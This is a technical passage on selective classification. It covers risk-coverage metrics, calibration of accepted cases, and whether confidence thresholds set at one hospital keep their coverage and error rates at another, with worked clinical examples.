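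Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on the CIFAR-10 test images when they compared the confidence score of a training method called Deep Gamblers with the entropy under Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but dropout had the better AURC. Four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors produced the peaks in its curve below 27% coverage. For both methods, the images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC partly measured mistakes in the dataset.

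In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers score rose from eighth place to third, while the same two scores shared first place under both measures. Traub and colleagues averaged each score's rank over 500 resampled versions of the test set, so the changes are probably not due to chance. These results show that the choice of measure affects the ranking, but they don't establish which measure is right.

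AUGRC also has a convenient closed form. Let $A$ be the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

This is the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, the first is wrong and would be accepted if the second one's score were the threshold. It is half the probability that both cases are wrong or that a wrong one outranks a correct one, though Traub and colleagues leave out the half when they describe it this way. For the clinic, 19 of the 21 pairs are in the right order, and the formula gives 0.065 instead of 0.080 because it assumes a smooth curve. The difference, $(1-a)/(2n)$, is negligible for a thousand cases.

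There is also a case for AURC. Franc and colleagues point out that it estimates the expected selective risk when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random, and selective risk is what an operator with a target coverage wants to minimise. At any one coverage, selective risk and generalized risk rank classifiers the same way, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. AURC and AUGRC therefore differ only in how they average selective risk across coverage levels. AURC weights all levels equally, whereas AUGRC weights each level in proportion to its coverage.

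Zhou and colleagues mention the objection but still use AURC, partly because it is a weighted average of losses and can serve directly as a training objective. Networks they fine-tuned on AURC had an AURC 5% to 13% lower on CIFAR-10, and 1% to 5% lower on CIFAR-100, than networks fine-tuned with the usual loss.

Weighting all coverages equally seems hard to defend when they include 1% or 2%, at which no clinic would run the software. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC that averages only over plausible coverages. For comparing methods in general, AUGRC looks like the better default because a few wrong labels can't dominate it.

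### Noise at low coverage

At coverage $c$, a test set of $n$ cases provides only $cn$ accepted cases for estimating the selective risk. With 500 test cases, the point at 5% coverage depends on 25 answers. If the true selective risk there is 2%, the curve has a 60% chance of showing 0% and otherwise shows 4% or more. Measuring a 2% risk to within one percentage point takes about 750 accepted cases, which at 10% coverage requires a test set of 7,500. Rabanser and Papernot's bound on sampling noise shrinks as the whole test set grows, but the noise at low coverage depends on the number of accepted cases.

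The points on a curve also share cases, so one early error affects every point to its right. If the first error is at rank 5, the risk there is 20%, and the next 15 answers must all be correct to bring it down to 5%. A spike at the left of a curve followed by a smooth decline may therefore come from a single early error, although some models really are wrong more often on their most confident cases.

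In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) tested a language model that reads an article about a randomized trial and classifies whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, lowered it or did neither. The model was wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 questions. At 80% coverage it was wrong on 25 of 975, or 2.6%, and its most confident 35% of answers contained no errors. AURC was 0.0128, compared with 0.0028 for a perfect ranking of the same answers, and AUGRC was 0.0105. By Traub and colleagues' formula, a correct answer outranked a wrong one about 88% of the time.

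Li gives no intervals for the points on the curve, but a standard binomial interval (Wilson's) for 25 errors in 975 answers is 1.7% to 3.8%. For the 427 answers without an error, the binomial bound used earlier for target risks gives an upper limit of 0.7% with 95% confidence. That limit is too optimistic if someone picks 35% because it is the last coverage without an error, since that choice depends partly on luck in the sample.

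Both calculations also treat the questions as independent, but the questions came from only 333 articles. Li therefore computed the intervals for overall results by resampling whole articles a thousand times. The interval for accuracy ran from 90.9% to 94.3%, about 15% wider than if the questions were independent. A hospital with several images per patient should likewise resample patients rather than images.

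The same procedure, called the *bootstrap*, can put a band around the whole curve:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many patients as the original.
2. Rank the sampled cases and compute the curve.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. At each coverage, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the selective risks.

Resampling works badly where there are no errors to resample. At 20% coverage, almost every resample of Li's data would contain no errors, so the band would have no width. The binomial bound is the better choice there.

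The areas under these curves are also uncertain. Li's bootstrap interval for AURC was 0.0082 to 0.0182, roughly 40% either way. The interval for AUGRC was 0.0069 to 0.0147, almost as wide in proportion, so using AUGRC didn't make the result much more precise here.

Zhou and colleagues studied how well the AURC of a sample estimates the AURC of the population. The estimate is weakest at the top of the ranking, where the true weight $-\ln p$ has no upper limit, but the weight in a sample of 100 can't exceed 5.2. On average, sample weights are too low for the most confident cases and too high for the others. They are also least reliable at the top. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the weight is about 0.03 for a case in the middle and 1.3 for the most confident one.

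Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. Going from 100 cases to 10,000 reduces that quantity about sevenfold. In their tests on photographs and product reviews, the estimate from small batches approached the value for the full test set as the batches grew. An approximation that Franc and colleagues had designed as a lower bound on AURC often stayed well below it. These results assume that the sample comes from the population of interest, and the paper leaves shifts between populations to future work.

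### Why a curve does not show whether a threshold transfers

A risk-coverage curve drawn from a new site's data has the same limitation as the ranked batches described earlier. The new site's cases are ranked afresh, so the point at 80% coverage corresponds to a threshold that accepts exactly 80% of them. A threshold carried over unchanged from another site may accept a different share.

Suppose clinic A sets a threshold of 0.72 for a target coverage of 80%, and clinics B and C adopt it unchanged. Each clinic has ten cases, and the classifier is wrong on its 6th, 9th and 10th most confident predictions at all three.

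| | Confidence scores | Coverage at 0.72 | Selective risk at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.89, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.63, 0.55 | 80% | 12.5% |
| Clinic B | 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.77, 0.71, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52 | 50% | 0% |
| Clinic C | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74 | 100% | 30% |

The three curves and all the areas under them are identical because they depend only on the order of the scores. The threshold depends on the scores' values, so the specialist at clinic B has to read five photographs instead of two, and at clinic C the model defers nothing and gives three wrong answers.

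A frozen threshold always lands on the new site's curve, but the curve doesn't show where. If $c$ is the target coverage and $c'$ the realised coverage, the change in selective risk has two parts:

$$R_{\text{new}}(c') - R_{\text{source}}(c) = \big[R_{\text{new}}(c) - R_{\text{source}}(c)\big] + \big[R_{\text{new}}(c') - R_{\text{new}}(c)\big].$$

Comparing the two sites' curves at the target coverage gives only the first bracket. At clinic C the first bracket is zero, so the second accounts for the whole increase of 17.5 percentage points.

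In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) report both the risk-coverage curve and the results of a frozen threshold. They trained three kinds of neural network to outline liver tumours on CT scans. They set confidence thresholds for 70% coverage on 15 scans from one outside source and applied them unchanged to 118 scans from another. They measured risk by how poorly the network's outline overlapped the expert's, and counted a scan as a complete failure if the two did not overlap at all.

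| Network | Excess AURC on the 118 scans | Complete failures at 70% coverage on the curve | Realised coverage at the frozen threshold | Complete failures at the frozen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.020 | 7.2% | 78.0% | 10.9% |
| State-space | 0.024 | 12.0% | 83.1% | 18.4% |
| Transformer | 0.029 | 15.7% | 40.7% | 4.2% |

The areas are computed only over coverages from 30% to 100%. It was hard to tell from the excess AURC that the transformer would answer 41% of scans instead of 70%. The failure rate at the frozen threshold is also misleading on its own, since the transformer looks safest there only because it answered fewer scans (48, compared with 92 for the convolutional network).

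With only 15 scans behind each threshold, chance gives the realised coverage a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The convolutional and state-space networks' misses are within or close to that range. The transformer missed by 29 points, more than twice the standard deviation, which Kutlu and colleagues attribute to a shift in the network's confidence between the two sources.

A test of whether a threshold transfers to a new site has to fix the threshold's value before anyone sees that site's scores. It should then report the share of new cases the classifier answered and the share of those answers that were wrong, each with an interval, alongside the target coverage and the selective risk at the source site. A study that reads the error rate at 80% coverage from the new site's own curve has in effect reset the threshold using that site's scores, so its result doesn't apply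 to a hospital that installs the software with the original threshold.

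## Selective calibration

Measuring selective risk at a new site normally requires labeling each accepted case with its true class. But the classifier outputs a probability with each answer, and if these probabilities are right, or *calibrated*, they give the expected error rate without any labels.

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability $a$, a share $a$ turn out to have the outcome. If it gives each of 200 patients a 30% risk of lung cancer, about 60 of them should develop it. Let $s(x)$ be the stated probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Then calibration means that, for every value $a$ that the classifier uses,

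$$E[y \mid s(x) = a] = a.$$

With more than two classes, calibration usually concerns only the top class. Among answers given with confidence $a$, a share $a$ should be correct.

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, ask for this property only among the cases that the system accepts. They call it *selective calibration*:

$$E[y \mid s(x) = a,\ g(x) = 1] = a.$$

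Selective calibration is different from low selective risk. Suppose a clinic's software accepts 100 patients, estimates a 30% risk of cancer for each, and 30 of them develop it. The accepted group is selectively calibrated, but if the software had to answer "cancer" or "no cancer", it would answer "no cancer" every time and be wrong about 30 patients. At another clinic, the software accepts 100 patients with a stated risk of 0.1% each, and three develop cancer. The selective risk is only 3%, but the patients' cancer rate is 30 times the stated risk.

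Good calibration doesn't imply a good ranking either. At a target coverage, only the order of the scores decides which cases pass. *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024) argues that choosing cases by confidence is sensible only if the model is sufficiently well calibrated, which seems too strict for this setting. Rabanser and Papernot greatly improved a network's calibration on CIFAR-100 with *temperature scaling*, which divides the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, but the network's selective accuracy came no closer to that of a perfect ranking.

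The *selective calibration error* measures the typical gap between stated and observed frequencies among accepted cases:

$$\Big(E\big[\,|E[y \mid s(x), g(x)=1] - s(x)|^q \,\big|\, g(x)=1\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

This is the average gap when $q = 1$, while $q = 2$ gives large gaps more weight. To estimate it, Fisch and colleagues sort the accepted cases by stated probability, split them into groups of equal size, and compare the average stated probability in each group with the share that had the outcome. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cautions that such estimates can be substantially biased when the groups have fixed boundaries, and that they depend on how the groups are drawn. A low error can also be uninformative. Software that gives everyone a 5% risk, in a population where 5% develop cancer, is perfectly calibrated but gives a doctor no information about any particular patient.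 Researchers therefore often also report the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, which penalises such forecasts.

### Calibration after a confidence threshold

Suppose that a classifier is calibrated over all cases, and that acceptance depends only on the stated probability. Take any value $a$ that the rule accepts. Every case with $s(x) = a$ then passes, so the condition $g(x) = 1$ excludes none of them, and

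$$E[y \mid s(x) = a,\ g(x) = 1] = E[y \mid s(x) = a] = a.$$

The accepted cases are therefore calibrated too. A threshold removes whole groups of cases with the same stated probability and leaves the other groups intact. (Accepting a random share of the cases tied at the threshold does no harm either, because a random draw doesn't change the expected frequency.)

The proof covers a threshold on the highest probability. With two classes it also covers entropy, which then depends only on that probability. It doesn't cover the variance of an ensemble, because two patients with the same average probability can have different variances.

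The proof fails when acceptance depends on something else. For example, we can sort the 200 patients with a stated risk of 30% by scan quality.

| Scans | Patients | Stated risk | Developed cancer | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 100 | 30% | 20 | 20% |
| Blurred | 100 | 30% | 40 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 30% | 60 | 30% |

The software is calibrated over all 200 patients. If it defers those with blurred scans, the accepted patients still have a stated risk of 30%, but only 20% of them develop cancer.

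Selecting on another feature can also repair calibration. Fisch and colleagues give a toy example in which the stated risks are right for one group of patients and too low for the rest. Suppose the second group is 20% of patients and their risk is understated by 10 percentage points. The average gap over all patients is then about 2 points. If a feature such as the make of scanner identifies the second group, deferring those patients reduces the gap to zero. A threshold on the stated risk couldn't do this, because every level of stated risk includes patients from both groups.

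They also prove that, for any classifier and any required coverage, some selector gives a calibration error no higher than the classifier has when it answers every case. This selector accepts the stated probabilities with the smallest gaps until it reaches the required coverage, so building it requires already knowing the gaps. Selection alone can't always bring the error to zero. If the software understates every patient's risk by 10 points, deferring some patients leaves the estimates for the rest just as wrong, and the probabilities themselves have to change. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo et al., 2024) combines selection with such a correction. On medical images and on tasks for which the model had no training examples, it reports significantly lower calibration error than a wide range of selection or recalibration methods.

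### Training a selector for calibration

Fisch and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a small second network, the selector, to defer cases whose stated probabilities are unreliable. Its inputs include the classifier's confidence, the predicted class and several measures of how unusual the case is, such as its average distance from the nearest training cases. The selector outputs a score $\tilde g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the system accepts the case if this score passes a threshold. The software may still show its answer for a deferred case, as long as it withholds or flags the probability.

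A single case can't reveal a calibration gap, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and a stated risk of 30% always differs from both. The training loss therefore compares pairs of cases. For a batch of $n$ cases with stated probabilities $s_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, its main part is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} |y_i - s_i|^q\, |y_j - s_j|^q\; \tilde g(x_i)\,\tilde g(x_j)\; k(s_i, s_j)\right)^{1/q}, \qquad k(s_i, s_j) = e^{-|s_i - s_j|/0.2}.$$

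The factor $k$, called a kernel, is 1 for two cases with the same stated probability and falls to 0.37 when their probabilities differ by 0.2. The loss is therefore largest when the selector gives high scores to cases whose stated probabilities are close to each other but far from the outcomes. Fisch and colleagues set $q = 2$. The weight $\lambda_1$ is constant.

They set out to minimise the "selective maximum mean calibration error", which is zero only if the accepted cases are calibrated. This error is hard to estimate from a batch, so they train on an upper bound, which isn't zero for calibrated cases. A patient with an accurate 30% forecast has an expected squared difference between forecast and outcome of $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$, compared with 0.02 for an accurate 2% forecast. The training loss therefore still favours confident cases to some extent, and only measuring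 the calibration of the accepted cases can show how well the selector works.

Deferring everyone would reduce this loss to zero. To prevent that, the full loss adds a penalty, $-\frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_i \log \tilde g(x_i)$, which grows without limit as a score approaches zero. The loss does not include the target coverage, so the same selector can be used at several coverages. After training, the percentile rule sets the final threshold from an unlabelled sample. Fisch and colleagues advise drawing this sample from the new site if possible.

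To prepare the selector for unfamiliar populations, they train it on simulated ones:

1. Draw 32 random alterations, and apply each to a batch of 1,024 training cases.
2. In each altered batch, set the threshold for the target coverage and measure the calibration error among the accepted cases. (For a selector that is to serve several target coverages, use the area under the curve of calibration error against coverage instead.)
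3. Keep the four batches with the highest error, and adjust the selector to reduce its loss on them.
4. Repeat with new alterations.

For photographs, an alteration is a random chain of operations such as rotation, shearing and contrast changes. For lung scans, it changes how often each hospital's scans appear, so one simulated population might come mostly from a few hospitals.

### Tests on damaged photographs and lung scans

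Fisch and colleagues tested the photograph selectors on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which are standard test sets degraded by noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts. None of these types of damage appeared in training. They had already adjusted the classifiers' probabilities by temperature scaling on undamaged images. For each task they trained the selector five times, tested it on five resampled test sets, and plotted calibration error against coverage. The area under this curve was 18% to 25% smaller with the selector than with standard scores such as the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10-C, the selector beat the confidence threshold for all 15 types of damage. Two outlier scores sometimes left the accepted cases worse calibrated than if the classifier had answered everything.

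The medical test used a network that reads a chest CT scan and estimates the risk of lung cancer within six years. The network was trained on scans from the US National Lung Screening Trial, and the selector was trained on 6,282 further scans from the trial's 33 hospitals. The test set was 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. The hospital's patients met the trial's criteria for age and smoking, but their scans included every type of chest CT, while the trial had used low-dose screening scans.

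The selector again had lower calibration error than the other scores, but the results varied more than they did on photographs. *Calibrated Selective Classification* calls the advantage substantial in the preprint but only an improvement in the journal version. The labels were also imperfect, because some patients lacked six years of follow-up and the researchers counted anyone without a recorded diagnosis as free of cancer. Missed cancers would make accurate forecasts look too high, so the measured calibration error partly reflects gaps in the hospital's records.

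The confidence threshold mostly accepted patients with a stated risk near zero and deferred a disproportionate number of those who developed cancer. The patients accepted by the selector had a range of risks much closer to that of the whole group. This difference may matter more to a radiologist than the reduction in calibration error, since risk software that gives predictions mainly for healthy patients is little help.

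Selecting cases for better calibration can lower accuracy. On ImageNet-C, the model was significantly less accurate on the cases the selector accepted than on those that passed a confidence threshold, although on CIFAR-10-C and the lung scans the selector's accuracy was close to the best. An operator whose main concern is the number of wrong answers has little reason to switch from a confidence threshold to the selector.

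In all these tests, the researchers set the threshold on the test cases without their labels, so the results don't show how a threshold fixed beforehand would have performed.

### Forecasting selective risk without labels

If the accepted cases are calibrated at the new site, an answer with confidence $\kappa(x)$ has a chance $1 - \kappa(x)$ of being wrong. The forecast of selective risk is the average of these chances over the $m$ accepted cases:

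$$\hat R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(1 - \kappa(x_i)\big).$$

The three clinics that shared a threshold of 0.72 show how this can succeed or fail.

| | Cases answered | Average stated error | Actual selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| Clinic B | 5 | 14.4% | 0% |
| Clinic C | 10 | 9.1% | 30% |

The forecast is nearly right at clinic A, where the threshold was set, but it makes clinic C look the safest of the three when it is the worst. Chance could easily explain the result at clinic B, because if the confidences there were right, its five answers would contain no errors 45% of the time. If the confidences at clinic C were right, three or more errors would occur only about 5% of the time.

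Chance matters much less in larger samples. With 400 accepted cases and an average stated error of 5%, the observed error rate has a standard deviation of at most 1.1 percentage points around the forecast, if the probabilities are right. If they aren't, the forecast can miss the true selective risk by as much as the average calibration gap among the accepted cases. If that gap is 3 points and the forecast is 5%, the true risk could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The miss is smaller when some probabilities are too high and others too low, because those errors partly cancel.

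### When the new site breaks the calibration

A change of population tends to break calibration, and a hospital can't detect this without labels. Calibration can fail even under covariate shift, where each input keeps its label probabilities. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) explains that the observed frequency at a given score is an average over all the inputs that share that score, so it can change when the mix of those inputs changes. For example, if 90% of the patients with a stated risk of 30% at a new hospital had blurred scans, 38% of them would develop cancer.

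Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. They conclude that under such shifts the classifiers become "over-confidently wrong", which would make the forecast of selective risk too low. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that interpret images of the Earth's surface. As the shift grew more severe, deferring the least confident 10% of cases stopped improving accuracy, and the models' confidence couldn't reveal the shift.

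Calibration doesn't always get worse on unfamiliar data. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026), a molecule classifier had a calibration error of 0.075 when the data were split at random and 0.046 when they were split by molecular structure, which put unfamiliar types of molecules in the test set. But the share of positive cases also rose from 76% to 82%, so the structures may not be the reason for the improvement.

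Training on simulated shifts partly answers the objection. The selector doesn't need to be trained on the new site's particular shift if it has learned which kinds of case tend to get wrong probabilities. The results on photographs support this, since the test images were damaged in ways absent from training. The support is weaker for hospitals, because reweighting 33 screening hospitals can only produce mixtures of their scans, which never include a scanner that none of them used. Fisch and colleagues describe these simulated shifts as relatively weak and say that the method depends strongly on the choice of shifts.

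A reduction of 18% to 25% also leaves most of the error. If the calibration gap with a confidence threshold were 8 points at a new hospital, cutting it by a quarter would leave 6 points, which is too much for forecasting a selective risk of around 5%. The method doesn't come with a guarantee for the new site either. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows that calibration under covariate shift can be guaranteed, at least approximately, if one knows or can estimate well how much more or less common each kind of input is at the new site. If these ratios are unknown and can take any form, the paper calls the problem "hopeless".

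A hospital can check calibration without labelling its own cases if it assumes what kind of shift has occurred. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, reweight labelled cases from the source site to match the class proportions at the new one. Their estimate of calibration error at the new site is valid under prevalence shift, when cases within each class look the same at both sites. If the new hospital's scanner also changes how diseased lungs look, the estimate can be wrong.

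## When a threshold set at one site holds at another

Two hospitals can differ in which patients they see, how they measure them and how they decide who has the disease. Only some of these differences change a frozen threshold's coverage, its selective risk or both.

### How sites differ

*Case mix* is the make-up of a site's patients: their ages, the severity of their illness and anything else that makes them easy or hard to classify. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) also includes how often the disease occurs. It compared four samples from studies of deep vein thrombosis (DVT), a blood clot in a leg vein, and used the first to build a model that predicts who has a clot. For each of the other samples, the researchers then trained another model to predict whether a patient came from that sample or the first.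 The last column shows how well this model separated the two samples, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Sample | Setting | Patients | Had DVT | Had cancer | Abnormal blood test for clots | Separability from first sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Primary care | 1,295 | 22% | 6% | 69% | |
| Validation 1 | Primary care | 791 | 16% | 5% | 72% | 0.56 |
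| Validation 2 | Primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 5% | 46% | 0.71 |
| Validation 3 | Hospital | 1,756 | 23% | 13% | 52% | 0.68 |

The hospital sample and the development sample had almost the same rate of DVT, but their patients were fairly easy to tell apart. A hospital that compares only its disease rate with the source site's can therefore miss a large difference in case mix.

Case mix can change in two ways that are simple enough to reason about. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs $x$ have a different distribution at the new site, but the same input has the same label probabilities:

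$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \ne P_{\text{source}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{source}}(y \mid x).$$

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives the example of a model that uses age and diabetes to predict a heart attack or similar event within ten years. If a diabetes clinic adopts the model from a general practice, it will apply it to many more diabetics. This is covariate shift as long as a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk at both places.

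Under *prevalence shift*, the classes occur in different proportions, but cases within a class look the same:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \ne P_{\text{source}}(y), \qquad P_{\text{new}}(x \mid y) = P_{\text{source}}(x \mid y).$$

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Moving software between the two kinds of centre would involve a prevalence shift. It would be a pure prevalence shift only if malignant tumours looked the same at both kinds of centre, and benign tumours did too.

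Van Amsterdam argues that which of the two to expect depends on what causes what. In prognosis, a patient's present condition leads to the outcome, so a different set of patients mainly changes $P(x)$. In diagnosis, the disease produces the findings, so the change is mainly in $P(y)$. For images, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole can't change the result of a biopsy, so the disease comes before the image. But it could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", because the dermatologist decides by how the mole looks.

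The evidence for this division is thin. Prevalence shift alone would leave a model's ability to rank patients unchanged, so van Amsterdam predicted that this ability would vary less between sites for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones. In 1,170 validations of cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in ranking ability was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. He also notes that reviews of diagnostic tests find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which would not happen if only prevalence changed.

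Measurement can change too. Castro and colleagues call this "acquisition shift" and describe a model that learned from high-resolution 3-tesla research scans of the brain and then has to read scans from an ordinary 1.5-tesla machine. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) instead lists differences between scanners as a common cause of covariate shift. That classification is right only if the same image has the same label probabilities at both sites. If noise from the new scanner makes healthy tissue look the way a lesion looked on the old one, those probabilities have changed.

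Van Calster and colleagues give a worrying example of how much a model can depend on the equipment. A network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays ranked a fracture above a non-fracture 78% of the time. After researchers matched the two groups of patients on age, pain and similar features, and on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, this fell to 52%, hardly better than guessing. The network had apparently relied on patient features and hospital routines that happen to go with fractures, and another hospital may have different routines. Van Calster and colleagues also warn that measuring patients under a stricter protocol than the one in the development data can make a model's predictions worse.

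Labelling also differs between sites. Among 27 studies of models that predict delirium, some identified delirium with bedside questionnaires and others used nurses' observations or a later review of the records, and the reported rate of delirium varied widely. When seven expert radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. A change in labelling can change the *measured* selective risk even if the software gives the same answers to the same patients. It can't affect coverage, because the software computes its scores without the labels.

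The "new site" may also be the same hospital some years later. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. When a study in Britain and Ireland began in 2001, the model's average predicted risk was 5.6% and the actual death rate was 4.1%. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. The model's ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic decline over those years. But a fixed rule that cleared patients with a predicted risk below 5% would probably have cleared fewer of them over time, even though surgery was getting safer.

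The scores alone often don't show which kind of shift has occurred. A change in how the images look can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024).

### What has to stay the same

A frozen threshold keeps both its coverage and its selective risk if three premises hold:

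1. The same share of cases scores at or above the threshold.
2. Among those accepted cases, the scores have the same distribution.
3. At each score above the threshold, the classifier has the same chance of being wrong.

The first premise is just another way of stating that coverage holds. To see why the other two are enough for selective risk, let $e(s)$ be the error rate among cases with score $s$. Then

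$$R = \sum_{s \ge \theta} \Pr\big(\kappa(x) = s \mid \kappa(x) \ge \theta\big)\, e(s).$$

Premise 2 fixes the weights in this average and premise 3 fixes the error rates, so the average can't change. Selective risk doesn't depend on premise 1. If a new site had half as many cases above the threshold, but those cases had the same distribution of scores and the same error rates, its selective risk would be the same, but its specialists would have far more cases to read.

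The premises place no condition on the deferred cases except their number, so the scores below the threshold could be completely different at the new site without affecting either result. Debeaupuis (2025) makes a similar point in *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding* about thresholds that separate "diseased" from "healthy". Two hospitals' score distributions may differ a great deal overall, but the decision depends on how far they differ at the threshold. Debeaupuis bounds the expected loss from errors at the second hospital by the sum of the differences at the threshold and the change in prevalence, and stresses that this bound does not guarantee a good result at the new site.

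A hospital can check the first two premises by running the software on its own unlabelled cases and comparing the scores with the source site's, but it needs labelled cases to check the third.

The first DVT validation sample shows why checking scores isn't enough. On the log-odds scale, the predicted risks in that sample and the development sample had means of −1.72 and −1.75 and standard deviations of 1.45 and 1.47. A threshold on those scores would probably have produced about the same coverage in both. But 16% of the patients in the validation sample had DVT, against 22% in the development sample, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap that large in samples of 791 and 1,295. Since the predicted risks were about the same, the model must have overstated the risk in the new sample by roughly 6 percentage points on average. Its "no clot" answers would have been safer than they appeared,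 and its "clot" answers less safe. (Debray and colleagues still judged that the model needed no extensive updating for any of the three samples.)

### Easier and harder sites

Suppose a clinic's retinal photographs are either easy or hard. At its frozen threshold, the software accepts 90% of the easy ones and is wrong on 2% of those it accepts. It accepts 40% of the hard ones and is wrong on 15% of those. If a share $q$ of the photographs are easy, then

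$$\phi = 0.90\,q + 0.40\,(1-q), \qquad R = \frac{0.90\,q \times 0.02 + 0.40\,(1-q) \times 0.15}{\phi}.$$

Now keep these four rates the same everywhere, and change only the share of easy cases.

| Easy cases | Coverage | Hard cases among those accepted | Selective risk | Wrong answers per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 2% | 2.3% | 20 |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 3.3% | 26 |
| 50% | 65% | 31% | 6.0% | 39 |
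| 20% | 50% | 64% | 10.3% | 52 |

If the clinic set its threshold on a mix of cases that was 80% easy, and a second clinic where only half are easy adopts it, coverage falls from 80% to 65% and selective risk rises from 3.3% to 6.0%. The second clinic's specialists have to read 35% of the photographs instead of 20%. The software also gives more wrong answers per 1,000 patients, even though it gives fewer answers overall.

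In the other direction, a threshold set at the clinic with 50% easy cases gives a coverage of 65% and a selective risk of 6.0% there. At the easier clinic, the same threshold gives 80% and 3.3%. The selective risk is lower only because the patients are different, so the second clinic would be wrong to take it as evidence of better software.

Coverage falls at a harder site because the confidence score partly separates easy cases from hard ones, so the threshold defers more cases when more are hard. This fall isn't itself a fault. If the score couldn't separate them and the software accepted 80% of both kinds, coverage would stay at 80% whatever the mix. With the same error rates among accepted cases, selective risk would then be 4.6% at the easier clinic and 8.5% at the harder one, both higher than with a score that partly separates the cases. Steady coverage is therefore less reassuring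 than a hospital might expect.

The same calculation works for any number of groups, or for inputs that vary continuously. Let $w(x)$ be the number of times more common an input is at the new site than at the source, and let $e(x)$ be the chance that the classifier is wrong on it. In the covariate-shift setting of Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, $e(x)$ stays fixed and only the mix changes, so the new site's results are reweighted averages over the source site:

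$$\phi_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{source}}[w(x)\,g(x)], \qquad R_{\text{new}} = \frac{E_{\text{source}}[w(x)\,e(x)\,g(x)]}{E_{\text{source}}[w(x)\,g(x)]}.$$

When easy cases fall from 80% to 50% of patients, each easy case gets weight $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each hard case gets weight $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. At the source, accepted easy cases make up 72% of all patients and accepted hard cases 8%, so coverage at the new site is $0.625 \times 72\% + 2.5 \times 8\% = 65\%$, as before.

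### Changes that cancel out

Coverage or selective risk may also stay the same by coincidence, because two changes pull in opposite directions. Suppose that the clinic with half easy cases also has a different camera, and that the software is more confident on its photographs. It accepts 95% of the easy cases there and 65% of the hard ones. Coverage is

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 65\% = 80\%,$$

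exactly the target. But 41% of the accepted cases are now hard, compared with 10% at the source. If the error rates among accepted cases are still 2% and 15%, selective risk is 7.3%, more than twice what it was at the source and higher than the 6.0% it would have been with the old camera. Selective risk would also return to 3.3% if the new camera happened to cut the error rate on accepted hard cases to about 5%. In that case both results would match the source site's, although the mix of patients, the acceptance rates and one of the error rates had all changed.

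Such a match is established only for one set of patients at one time. If the clinic replaces the camera, or a nearby practice starts referring more difficult patients, the two changes may no longer offset each other. The three premises are sufficient for a threshold to transfer but not necessary, so finding the same coverage and selective risk at a new site doesn't prove that they hold.

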